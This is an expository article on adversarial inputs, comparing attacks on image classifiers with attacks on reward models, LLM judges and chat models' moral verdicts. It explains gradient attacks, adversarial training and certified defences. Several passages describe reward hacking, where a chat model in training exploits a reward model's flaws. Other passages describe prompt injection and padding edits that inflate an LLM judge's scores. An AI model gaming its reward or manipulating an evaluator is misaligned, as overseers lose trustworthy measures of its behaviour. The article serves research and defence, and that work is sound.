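# Adversarial inputs against learned value judgments, compared with adversarial inputs against perception

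## Image classifiers, reward models and LLM judges

An adversarial input is one that a person or an automatic search has chosen to make a machine learning model judge it wrongly. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where models make perceptual judgments, which are answers about what an input shows. A change too small for anyone to notice can make a neural network misname the object in a photograph. Language models now also make value judgments, which are answers about how good, preferable or permissible something is. They grade other models' answers, pick the better of two essays and tell people who was at fault in a family quarrel. Carefully chosen text can make these judgments wrong too.

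### From pixels to a label

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. An image classifier passes all these numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear step between layers. The last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which engineers treat as probabilities. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability. During training, an algorithm makes small adjustments to the network's parameters (the numbers the network multiplies by) so that the correct class gets a higher probability. AlexNet, a network that appears in several early attack papers, chooses among 1,000 classes and was trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection.

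### Reward models

A reward model learns from human comparisons of chatbot replies, because people can usually say which of two replies they like better but cannot label a reply with its true quality on a fixed scale. Developers build one by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next word with a small linear layer that produces a single number, the reward, for a prompt and reply together. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), reward models range from 350 million parameters to versions built on a 70-billion-parameter language model.

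Each training example consists of a prompt, the response an annotator chose and the response the annotator rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects rewards to choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the network gives response A a reward of 2.0 and response B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and its sigmoid is about 0.82, so the model predicts that annotators would prefer A about 82% of the time. Equal rewards would give 0.5. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.20 and the parameters change little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.70 and a much larger update raises B's reward and lowers A's.

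The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding the same constant to every score therefore doesn't change the predicted preferences, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A reward of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and a reward model is identifiably wrong only when it ranks two responses in the wrong order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons rather than an absolute measure, and treats the Bradley-Terry formula as an approximation to a messier process of human feedback.

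Reward models are mainly used as training targets. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chat model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts, then used 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning stage. The chat model can produce far more kinds of response than annotators compared, and the reward model must extrapolate to score the unfamiliar ones.

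### LLM judges

An LLM judge is an ordinary chat model prompted to evaluate something, with no special training. A program extracts the verdict from its reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the method. With its pointwise prompt, the judge receives a question and one answer, and gives a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10. With its pairwise prompt, the judge receives two answers, labelled A and B, and chooses A, B or a tie. For mathematics problems, the prompt can also include a correct solution for comparison.

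*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) represents the general case as $R = P_\theta(X, C)$, where $X$ is the material to evaluate, $C$ is the context containing the instructions and criteria, and $R$ is the verdict. The formula separates $X$ from $C$, but the model receives them as one stream of text. This makes prompt injection possible, where the model obeys a sentence inside the submitted material as if it were an instruction. A standard reward model can only score its input, so prompt injection is hardly possible against it.

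In 2023 GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched those of human experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts matched each other. But its verdict could change with the order of the answers, which is irrelevant to their quality. When Zheng and colleagues gave the judges two answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question, then swapped them, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. This was a hard test because the two answers were often about equally good. With answers from a strong and a weak model, GPT-4's consistency rose to 98.8%. All these models are long out of date, but the remedy is still to run the judge in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

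### Moral verdicts

A chat model can also give a moral verdict, a statement of who is at fault or what is permissible in a situation that someone describes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measures such verdicts using 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people recount a conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. For each post, the prompt asked four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) for a paragraph of explanation and one of five labels: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information.

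Ordinary users don't send a list of labels, so the study included a version with only the story and no instructions. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the free-form advice into the five categories. When two people labelled 100 of these replies by hand, they agreed on only 66.1%, though they agreed on 88.7% when the question was just whether the reply blamed the narrator. Some apparent changes of verdict will therefore come from the sorting. Others will come from chance, since chat models choose their words partly at random and can give different verdicts on the same story. The noise floor is the share of verdicts that change when a model is given the same story again, and changes can be attributed to an edit only if they occur more often than that.

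### A change within a budget

Write $x$ for an input, $f(x)$ for the model's answer and $y(x)$ for the correct answer, and suppose the model starts out right, so that $f(x) = y(x)$. An adversarial example is a changed input $x + d$ that meets three conditions:

$$\text{size}(d) \le \epsilon, \qquad y(x+d) = y(x), \qquad f(x+d) \ne y(x+d)$$

The change is small, the correct answer stays the same, and the model's answer becomes wrong. The limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the change is the perturbation budget. For images, it is often the most that any single pixel value may change. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses an $\epsilon$ of 16 or less, on a scale from 0 to 255, in most of its experiments, because people perceive such a change as faint noise, if at all. In vision, a tight budget also keeps the correct answer the same, because the picture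 still shows the same thing if nobody can see the difference.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the discovery of adversarial inputs to deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They tested researchers' assumption that a network which labels a photograph correctly will also label nearly identical images correctly. They picked a wrong label and used an optimization algorithm to search for the smallest change $d$ that would produce it. They report that the search succeeded for every network and sample they studied. AlexNet correctly labelled one set of randomly chosen photographs, but labelled them all "ostrich" after changes that a reader of the paper can see only under magnification. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the figures hardly legible still left the classifier right about half the time, whereas optimized changes roughly a sixteenth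 as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier because their effects add up across many inputs. A purely linear model multiplies each of $n$ input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$ and every input moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a step of 0.007, the total rises by 10.5, although no single input has moved noticeably. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same method to work.

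Their attack follows directly from the argument. For each pixel, compute whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the model's loss, then move every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction:

$$d = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the loss and $\nabla_x J$ is its gradient, the list of those per-pixel effects. Computing it takes one pass through the network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the example that made the method famous, a picture of a panda that the network GoogLeNet labels a gibbon after the change. The step was 0.007, the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can store. With a much larger step, a quarter of the full brightness range, one network misread 89.4% of altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. These results come from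 networks built in 2013 and 2014 and don't measure how well today's classifiers resist attack.

Text has no pixels to adjust, so in an attack on a value judgment $d$ is an edit, such as a synonym, an added sentence or a different narrator. One early example is the "repetitive list" test of Zheng and colleagues. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original one. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated the padded answer above the original in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. Anyone can see the edit, but it counts as an attack because padding should not make an answer better. That is a claim about quality, and limiting the number of words in the edit cannot guarantee that it is true. For contested values, people may dispute such a claim.

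Reward models need one more adjustment, because a single reward cannot be wrong on its own. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) define a successful attack as a pair of responses to the same prompt where the reward model gives the worse response the higher score. To determine which response is worse, they use another reward model as ground truth in simulations, and human or LLM judges elsewhere.

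### Inputs built from nothing

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes an attack that starts from random pixels or regular patterns instead of a normal input. The attack altered these at random, kept the changes that raised the network's confidence in a given class, and repeated. Within 50 rounds, it produced images that looked like static to a person but that a network for reading handwritten digits classified with more than 99.99% confidence. A network that sorted photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes was harder to fool. After 20,000 rounds, images that started as random pixels reached at least 99% confidence for only 45 classes. Images that started as regular patterns did far better, with a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

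An input may fool a classifier without any search. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 samples of random noise, and it assigned more than half its probability to a single digit for 98.35% of them. They attributed this to linearity too, because a linear model's outputs grow more extreme the further an input lies from the training data.

The formal definition above does not fit such images, because there is no original $x$ and no budget, and the correct answer is "none of these", which the classifier cannot give. Its error is its high confidence. A reward model has the same weakness, arguably in a worse form, because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a reward computed by a linear layer has no upper limit. The attack by Bukharin and colleagues is of this kind. It trains a language model to write whole responses that one reward model scores high and another scores low,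 and it found high-scoring responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) places both kinds of attack on one scale, from the strictest limits on what the attacker may submit to the loosest. Under the strictest, the attacker may only make changes that nobody could detect. Under the next, the attacker may make a change of any size that preserves the content, as when a pirate crops a video of a boxing match to stream it past a copyright filter. Looser limits require only that the input look real or contain certain content, and under the loosest the attacker may submit anything. Gilmer and colleagues complained that research on defences had concentrated on small perturbations, which match few real security problems. Attacks on value judgments mostly fall further along the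 scale, where the edit is visible and the attacker relies on the model to misjudge it.

### Access and attackers

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, as Goodfellow's method requires. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, sometimes with a cap on the number of tries. White-box attacks are possible on a model that anyone can download, but normally not on a commercial chat model behind an interface.

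Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network often work on another, even one with different training data, so an attacker can build an input using their own model and use it against someone else's. Among six small digit classifiers, examples made for one caused error rates of 2% to 87.1% on the others, with the highest rate between two linear models that differed only in a training setting. Kurakin and colleagues tested printed copies of altered photographs. When they pointed a phone at the prints, an image recognition app failed to recognize a washing machine, even though they had not used the app's model to make the images.

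The attacker against an image classifier is normally an outsider who controls what is shown to the camera or uploaded. LLM judges also face outsiders, who can be anyone whose work the judge evaluates, such as the developer of a model on a leaderboard or the author of a paper under automated review. This outsider wants a particular verdict, writes the material being judged, and usually has black-box access.

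When a model gives moral verdicts, the possible manipulator is the user. Someone who asks a chat model about a dispute supplies all the facts and chooses the point of view. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva imitate this by adding single sentences in which the narrator claims to have done nothing wrong or reports that friends agree. Such a user may be sincere, but either way the model has only one account to go on.

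Reward models have an unusual adversary in the chat model being trained. The reinforcement learning algorithm tries out responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so if the reward model overrates some kind of bad response, training will tend to find and reinforce it. This is called reward hacking. It requires no intention to deceive, and in the standard setup it doesn't use the reward model's gradients. In effect, it is a black-box attack with far more queries than most outside attackers could make, against a target that typically stays fixed while the chat model adapts. Gilmer and colleagues class adversarial robustness in general as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it, and RLHF deliberately optimizes for the reward model's score.

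Developers do impose something like a perturbation budget. The standard training objective subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$\text{reward} - \beta \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The term $D_{KL}$ measures how far the chat model's distribution over responses, $\pi$, has drifted from the distribution it started with, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Lambert's textbook uses the term "KL budget", but the penalty applies to the model's average behaviour and doesn't limit any single response. Unlike a cap on pixel changes, it also gives no assurance that the correct judgment has stayed the same.

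## How robust image classifiers are now

The best defended image classifiers keep most of their accuracy against an attacker who can make only tiny changes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report that one of them, Swin-L, correctly classifies 79.7% of 1,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. It still classifies 62.3% correctly after a strong attack that can change each colour value by up to 4 on the scale from 0 to 255, a limit written as 4/255. Swin-L's resistance comes from adversarial training, which is training on attacked images, usually generated by projected gradient descent.

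### Projected gradient descent

The attack by Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient once and takes one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each of them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built both their attacks and their defence on it. One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

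where $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $L$ the loss, $\theta$ the network's parameters, $\alpha$ the step size and $S$ the set of allowed changes. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Take one step as in Goodfellow's attack, but of size $\alpha$.
3. Project the result back into the allowed set (the operation $\Pi$). With a limit of $\epsilon$ per value, any value that has strayed further than $\epsilon$ from the original goes back to the limit.
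4. Repeat from step 2.

For CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained on attacks that changed pixel values in seven steps of size 2, with a limit of 8 on the total change. Without the projection, which brings values back within that limit, the seven steps could change a pixel value by as much as 14.

A gradient-based attack can get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss, so its failure might be weak evidence that a classifier is robust. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They were extrapolating from two small datasets, and they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist.

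### Training against the worst allowed change

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximization represents the attack, and the outer minimization represents training against it. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates the parameters using the altered images and their original labels. By Danskin's theorem, this update reduces the worst-case loss if the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition quite holds for a real network, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

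The set $S$ must be fixed first, and no change in it may turn the picture into something else, because training gives $x+\delta$ the label of $x$. On a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same grey square, which no classifier can label. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which must have come from an attack too weak to find this change.

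The defence covers only the changes in $S$. If the worst-case loss is small, no change inside the set fools the network, but changes outside it still might. On handwritten digits, a network trained with a limit of 0.3 lost accuracy sharply just beyond 0.3. The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested an ImageNet network that had been trained against changes with a limit on each colour value. It scored 45.2% under attack when that limit was 4/255, but 6.5% when the attack was instead limited to a total (Euclidean) length of 3.0. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, moving every value by 4/255 makes a change of length 6.1, so the second attack was allowed a smaller total change but could concentrate it on fewer colour values.

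In 2017, adversarially trained networks were much more robust on digits than on CIFAR-10. A single-step attack cut an undefended digit network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, while the adversarially trained one scored 89.3% under the strongest attack in the study. On CIFAR-10, the trained network scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Network size and the quality of the training attack both mattered. Small networks trained against PGD learned nothing and gave the same answer to every image. When large perturbations were allowed, networks trained only on single-step examples adapted to that attack's peculiarities and had no resistance to PGD.

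### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training leaves open whether an attack exists that nobody has tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that none exists within a certain distance. They start from any classifier $f$ and build a second one, $g$, which adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs $f$ on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose $f$ gives the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then no change shorter than

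$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer of $g$. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64. If 99% of noisy copies get the top class and 1% another, it grows to 1.16.

The proof is easiest with two classes. Changing the image by $\delta$ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, and if $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The worst possible $f$ would place all its errors where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one, beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. After the shift, even that classifier returns the top class with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which stays above one half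 as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The proof doesn't depend on how $f$ works, so it applies to networks of any size.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from samples, and the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability instead of certainty. The certified radii are also small. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used a smoothed classifier that scored 67% on unaltered images, and certified that it classified 49% of images correctly under every change of length up to 0.5. At a radius of 3.0, the certified share was 12%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each colour value by a third of one brightness step. The guarantee therefore covers much smaller changes than the four steps (4/255) at which researchers usually test adversarially trained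 networks.

### Defences that failed under better attacks

Unless a classifier's robustness has been proved, its score under attack is an upper limit, because a better attack can only lower it. Much of the field's history consists of better attacks lowering published scores. Nicholas Carlini wrote many papers showing that published defences did not work. Yet testing a defence should be easy, as Carlini points out in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, because anyone who can train a network by gradient descent can also attack it that way.

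The talk includes a recent example from a leading computer security conference, a defended CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy. When Carlini ran the attack supplied with the defence, the classifier's accuracy on a sample of images rose to 100%, presumably because the attack was moving in the wrong direction. Carlini changed one character in the code so that the attack lowered the loss instead of raising it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

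This is an instance of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless or misleading without removing the adversarial examples. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) collects other instances from the literature. Seven defences from a single conference in 2018 relied on masked gradients, and all of them failed once attackers worked around the masking. Diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean a picture before classifying it, looked strong until 2025, when researchers computed its gradients correctly and accounted for its randomness.

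The field's remedy was AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings, so the inventors of a defence cannot mistune it. Croce and Hein (2020) describe it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD with different loss functions. The third (FAB) looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth (Square Attack) searches at random without gradients, which helps against defences that mask gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. According to Talluri, when Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 defended models, accuracy was lower than published in all but one case, often by over 10 percentage points.

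RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, had more than 120 defended models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It also lists the best known accuracy for each model. Scionis and colleagues checked how much AutoAttack misses by assembling larger groups of attacks. These lowered the scores of 13 models by a further 1.5 points on average when the limit applied to the total length of the change to the image, but did no better than AutoAttack when it applied to each colour value, so the leaderboard figures at 4/255 and 8/255 are probably not much inflated. The rankings are less dependable, because all ten ImageNet models in the study moved by at least two places as the budget varied, and RobustBench ranks at only one budget.

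### Current scores and their price

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the RobustBench leaders as of July 2026. The table lists them alongside the four ImageNet networks that Reznik and colleagues studied. All the budgets limit how much each colour value can change.

| Images and budget | Network | Unaltered | Under AutoAttack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% | Bunzel |
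| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 75.1% | 44.8% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.8% | 62.1% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | Reznik and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | Reznik and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | Reznik and colleagues |

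The scores in the top ImageNet rows are too close to rank reliably, since a score on 1,000 photographs has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

For comparison, undefended networks score about zero. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports attacks that cut the accuracy of ImageNet networks from 71% to 80% on ordinary photographs to 0.0% on altered ones. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 32/255, eight times the limit in the table. But Szegedy and colleagues fooled undefended networks with changes too small to see, so there is little reason to expect such networks to do much better at 4/255.

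Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen from 45.8% in 2017 to 75.3%, and the newer figure was measured against a stronger attack. Most of that progress came early. Carlini recalls that in 2020 the trend seemed to point to about 90% within a few years, but that accuracy then leveled off. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. An error rate of one in four under barely visible changes is still poor for a task that Carlini says any five-year-old can do.

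Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images, which papers on defences rarely show because they compare robust models with one another. Bunzel compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones. The 30 robust ImageNet models average 73.1% on unaltered photographs, 17.9 points below the best ordinary classifier. Adversarial training explains only part of that gap, because the best ordinary classifier also has a different design. Against ordinary networks of the same design, the average gap is 8.5 points on ImageNet, 7.6 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The CIFAR figures are rougher, since Bunzel often had to use a similar design when there was no published score for the exact one.

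### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

All these scores measure whether a network's answer stays correct when a photograph changes slightly. Reznik and colleagues asked whether robust networks also draw the boundaries between classes where people draw them. They paired the four ImageNet networks in the table in all six possible ways and searched for images that the two networks in a pair would confidently classify differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car.

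The search did not edit pixels. It adjusted 130 numbers that control BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. Of these, 128 determine the details of the picture and two set the mixture of the two classes. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 settings at a time and moved towards those with the lowest value of

$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x)$$

where $f_1(A \mid x)$ is the probability that the first network gives to class A and $f_2(B \mid x)$ the probability that the second gives to class B. The sum approaches zero only when both networks are almost certain of their different answers. Eight kinds of object make 56 ordered pairs of classes, and three images for each combination of classes and networks make 1,008 images. All of them contain something that looks like an object, although some of the objects are hard to name.

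Sixty people, not counting four excluded for failing checks for careless answers, each judged 168 images by choosing between the two classes and stating how sure they were. Each image received ten judgments. On the images built to set it against another network, each network matched a participant's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other nine participants matched that participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks also stayed near chance on images where all ten people agreed (45.3% to 54.5%) and when participants said they were certain (48.0% to 52.6%), so confusing images were not the cause.

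The experiment's design partly explains these scores. The two networks in a pair give opposite answers to every image, so a participant always agrees with exactly one of them, and the four scores have to average 50%. Individual scores could still have been far from 50%. In simulations, a network with human-like boundaries scored 85.5% to 87.9%, which lowered the other networks' scores. The scores near 50% therefore show that none of the four networks was noticeably closer to people than the others.

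Networks that had no part in making the images provide better evidence of a general mismatch. Each of the same four networks, when tested on images built from pairs of the other three, matched people between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust models from RobustBench agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, whereas two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images were chosen because good classifiers disagree about them, so the gap must be much smaller on everyday photographs. Among the 17 models, those with higher accuracy under attack did not agree detectably more with people, though a moderate relationship could go undetected in a sample of 17.

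This can happen because the min-max objective trains a network to keep its answer constant only within 4/255 of each training photograph. Two networks can both satisfy it and still put the boundary between lions and race cars in quite different places in the large space between the photographs, where the generated images lie. People still sort these images consistently, presumably because their idea of a lion does not depend on closeness to particular photographs. Reznik and colleagues therefore don't regard their result as a failure of robustness in the technical sense.

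Adversarial training does make networks more like people in some respects. In earlier work with small images, researchers built pictures that a robust and an ordinary network classified differently, and people tended to agree with the robust network's label. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying classifiers that learn what images of each class look like as a whole. Such classifiers matched human judgments better on small images, but nobody has yet tested whether they have human-like boundaries on ImageNet. Reznik and colleagues' own result covers only networks trained at 4/255, with one trained copy of each.

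### People shown adversarial images

People can often tell how a machine will label an adversarial image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed about 200 people 48 of the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet, and asked them to guess which of two labels AlexNet had assigned. They guessed right 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Crude cues such as colour could explain some of this, since an orange blob suits "bagel" better than "pinwheel", so a second experiment paired AlexNet's top label with its second-ranked label, for example "bagel" with "pretzel". People preferred the top label for 71% of the images.

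Across eight experiments, which also covered static-like images, altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise and textured 3D objects, between 81% and 98% of participants did better than chance. This measure is generous because it includes people who barely beat chance. Participants were also shown the candidate labels or example pictures, and few would have come up with "bagel" unaided. Zhou and Firestone compare the effect to seeing a dog in a cloud without believing it is one, a distinction that a classifier cannot express. They did not test changes too faint to see, like the one that makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, and doubted that anyone could guess the classifier's labels for those images.

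Adversarial images can also change what people report seeing, if people see them only briefly. Elsayed and colleagues built images to fool ten networks at once, some of which had an added layer that imitates the blur of human vision away from the centre of gaze. They showed the images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The changes were large enough to see but did not alter what the picture showed. People made more mistakes on these images than on unaltered ones.

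Noise alone might have that effect, so the experiment included two controls. The first turned the same change upside down, which preserved its statistics but meant it no longer fitted the picture. People classified these images more accurately than the adversarial ones, clearly for pets and vegetables but only marginally for snakes and spiders. The second used pictures of something else, such as an aeroplane, with a change designed to push networks towards "dog" or "cat". Participants had to choose between these two wrong answers, and they chose the targeted one more often than chance.

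With unlimited time, people generally named the altered pictures correctly. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain may be more robust because it uses the extra time for feedback processing that these networks lack. Or people may be just as vulnerable to images designed for brains, but not be fooled by images designed for networks. The experiment cannot show which is right, because every image in it was a transfer attack, designed to fool networks and then shown to people. Nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so people have never faced the kind of white-box attack that reduces an undefended network's accuracy to zero.

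## When a changed value judgment is a mistake

A picture of a cat still shows a cat after someone alters its pixels slightly, and people with time to look agree that it does. The definition of an adversarial example treats their agreement as the correct answer. The correct answer for a value judgment is less obvious. Suppose a chat model reads an account of a quarrel and blames the narrator, then blames the other party after a small edit to the account. To count this as an error, a researcher needs a reason why the two verdicts can't both be right.

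Researchers can compare a model's verdicts with human preference labels or with a checkable fact. They can also test for invariance by checking that a verdict stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. A model can pass any one of these tests and fail another.

### Agreement with human labels

The natural way to test a reward model is on pairs of replies that annotators have labelled but the model has not seen. If the model gives the higher score to a reply that nearly every annotator rejected, it is clearly wrong. When the choice is closer, the labels are weaker evidence of a mistake, because the same person often judges the same pair differently on another occasion.

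In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They repeated their choice in 17 of the 29 comparisons where they had first called one reply only slightly better, and in 34 of the other 46.

Such numbers limit the score that any model can reach. Suppose a person has a fixed preference in every pair, reports it with probability $p$, and slips independently each time. The chance of making the same choice twice is

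$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which equals 0.68 when $p = 0.8$. A model that knew everyone's fixed preferences perfectly would match only 80% of the labels. The other 20% would count as its errors, although the annotators had made them. This is a crude estimate, since it rests on ten people and ignores their option of calling the replies about the same.

People also disagree with each other. The experts in the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues agreed with one another roughly 80% of the time, but this figure isn't comparable with the earlier one because the questions and answers were different. Carelessness is only one cause of disagreement, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that traces it to ambiguous text, different interpretations and real differences in values.

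Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels express no preference. Annotators have to rate even routine greetings, on which few people have a view. They may also unknowingly answer different questions, if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. In the paper's data, dropping the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A model that had agreed with every original majority would be wrong on those prompts under the new majorities, even though the model had not changed.

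The form of the question can also change a value judgment. In six studies with 719 participants, *Moral preference reversals* found that when people judged each act separately, they rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one person indirectly to save a few. When they judged the acts side by side, the ranking reversed. Pointwise and pairwise labels can therefore contradict each other, and a model that matches one set will fail on the other.

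Labels also cannot reveal a mistake that all the annotators share. If none of them notices a false claim in a fluent reply, a reward model that overrates the reply has predicted their labels correctly.

### Agreement with a checkable fact

When a judge grades mathematics, its value judgment rests mainly on facts. If it gives full marks to a solution that ends with 17 × 6 = 112, it is wrong regardless of anyone's preferences, just as a classifier is wrong when it labels a panda a gibbon. A judge that approves a program that crashes as soon as it runs is wrong in the same way. Attacks on such judges give the clearest evidence that a value judgment is mistaken.

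However, the check covers only the factual part, so it cannot be used to rank two correct proofs by clarity. A judge that relied on a confident tone and happened to be right would also pass. In a family quarrel, it might be possible to check whether someone made a promise, but no record settles how much breaking it should count.

### Invariance

An invariance test can show that a model has made a mistake without anyone knowing the correct verdict. Suppose two inputs $x$ and $x'$ differ only in something irrelevant. The correct verdict is then the same for both, so if $f(x) \neq f(x')$, the model is wrong about at least one of them. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2016) applies this reasoning to people. Someone who thinks an act is wrong is committed to thinking it wrong when a speaker with a Scottish accent describes it.

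The argument also gives a minimum error rate. When a verdict flips within a pair, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, so a flip rate of 20% means that at least 10% of all verdicts are wrong. The true error rate can be much higher, because a model that always blames the narrator never flips but is wrong whenever the narrator is innocent.

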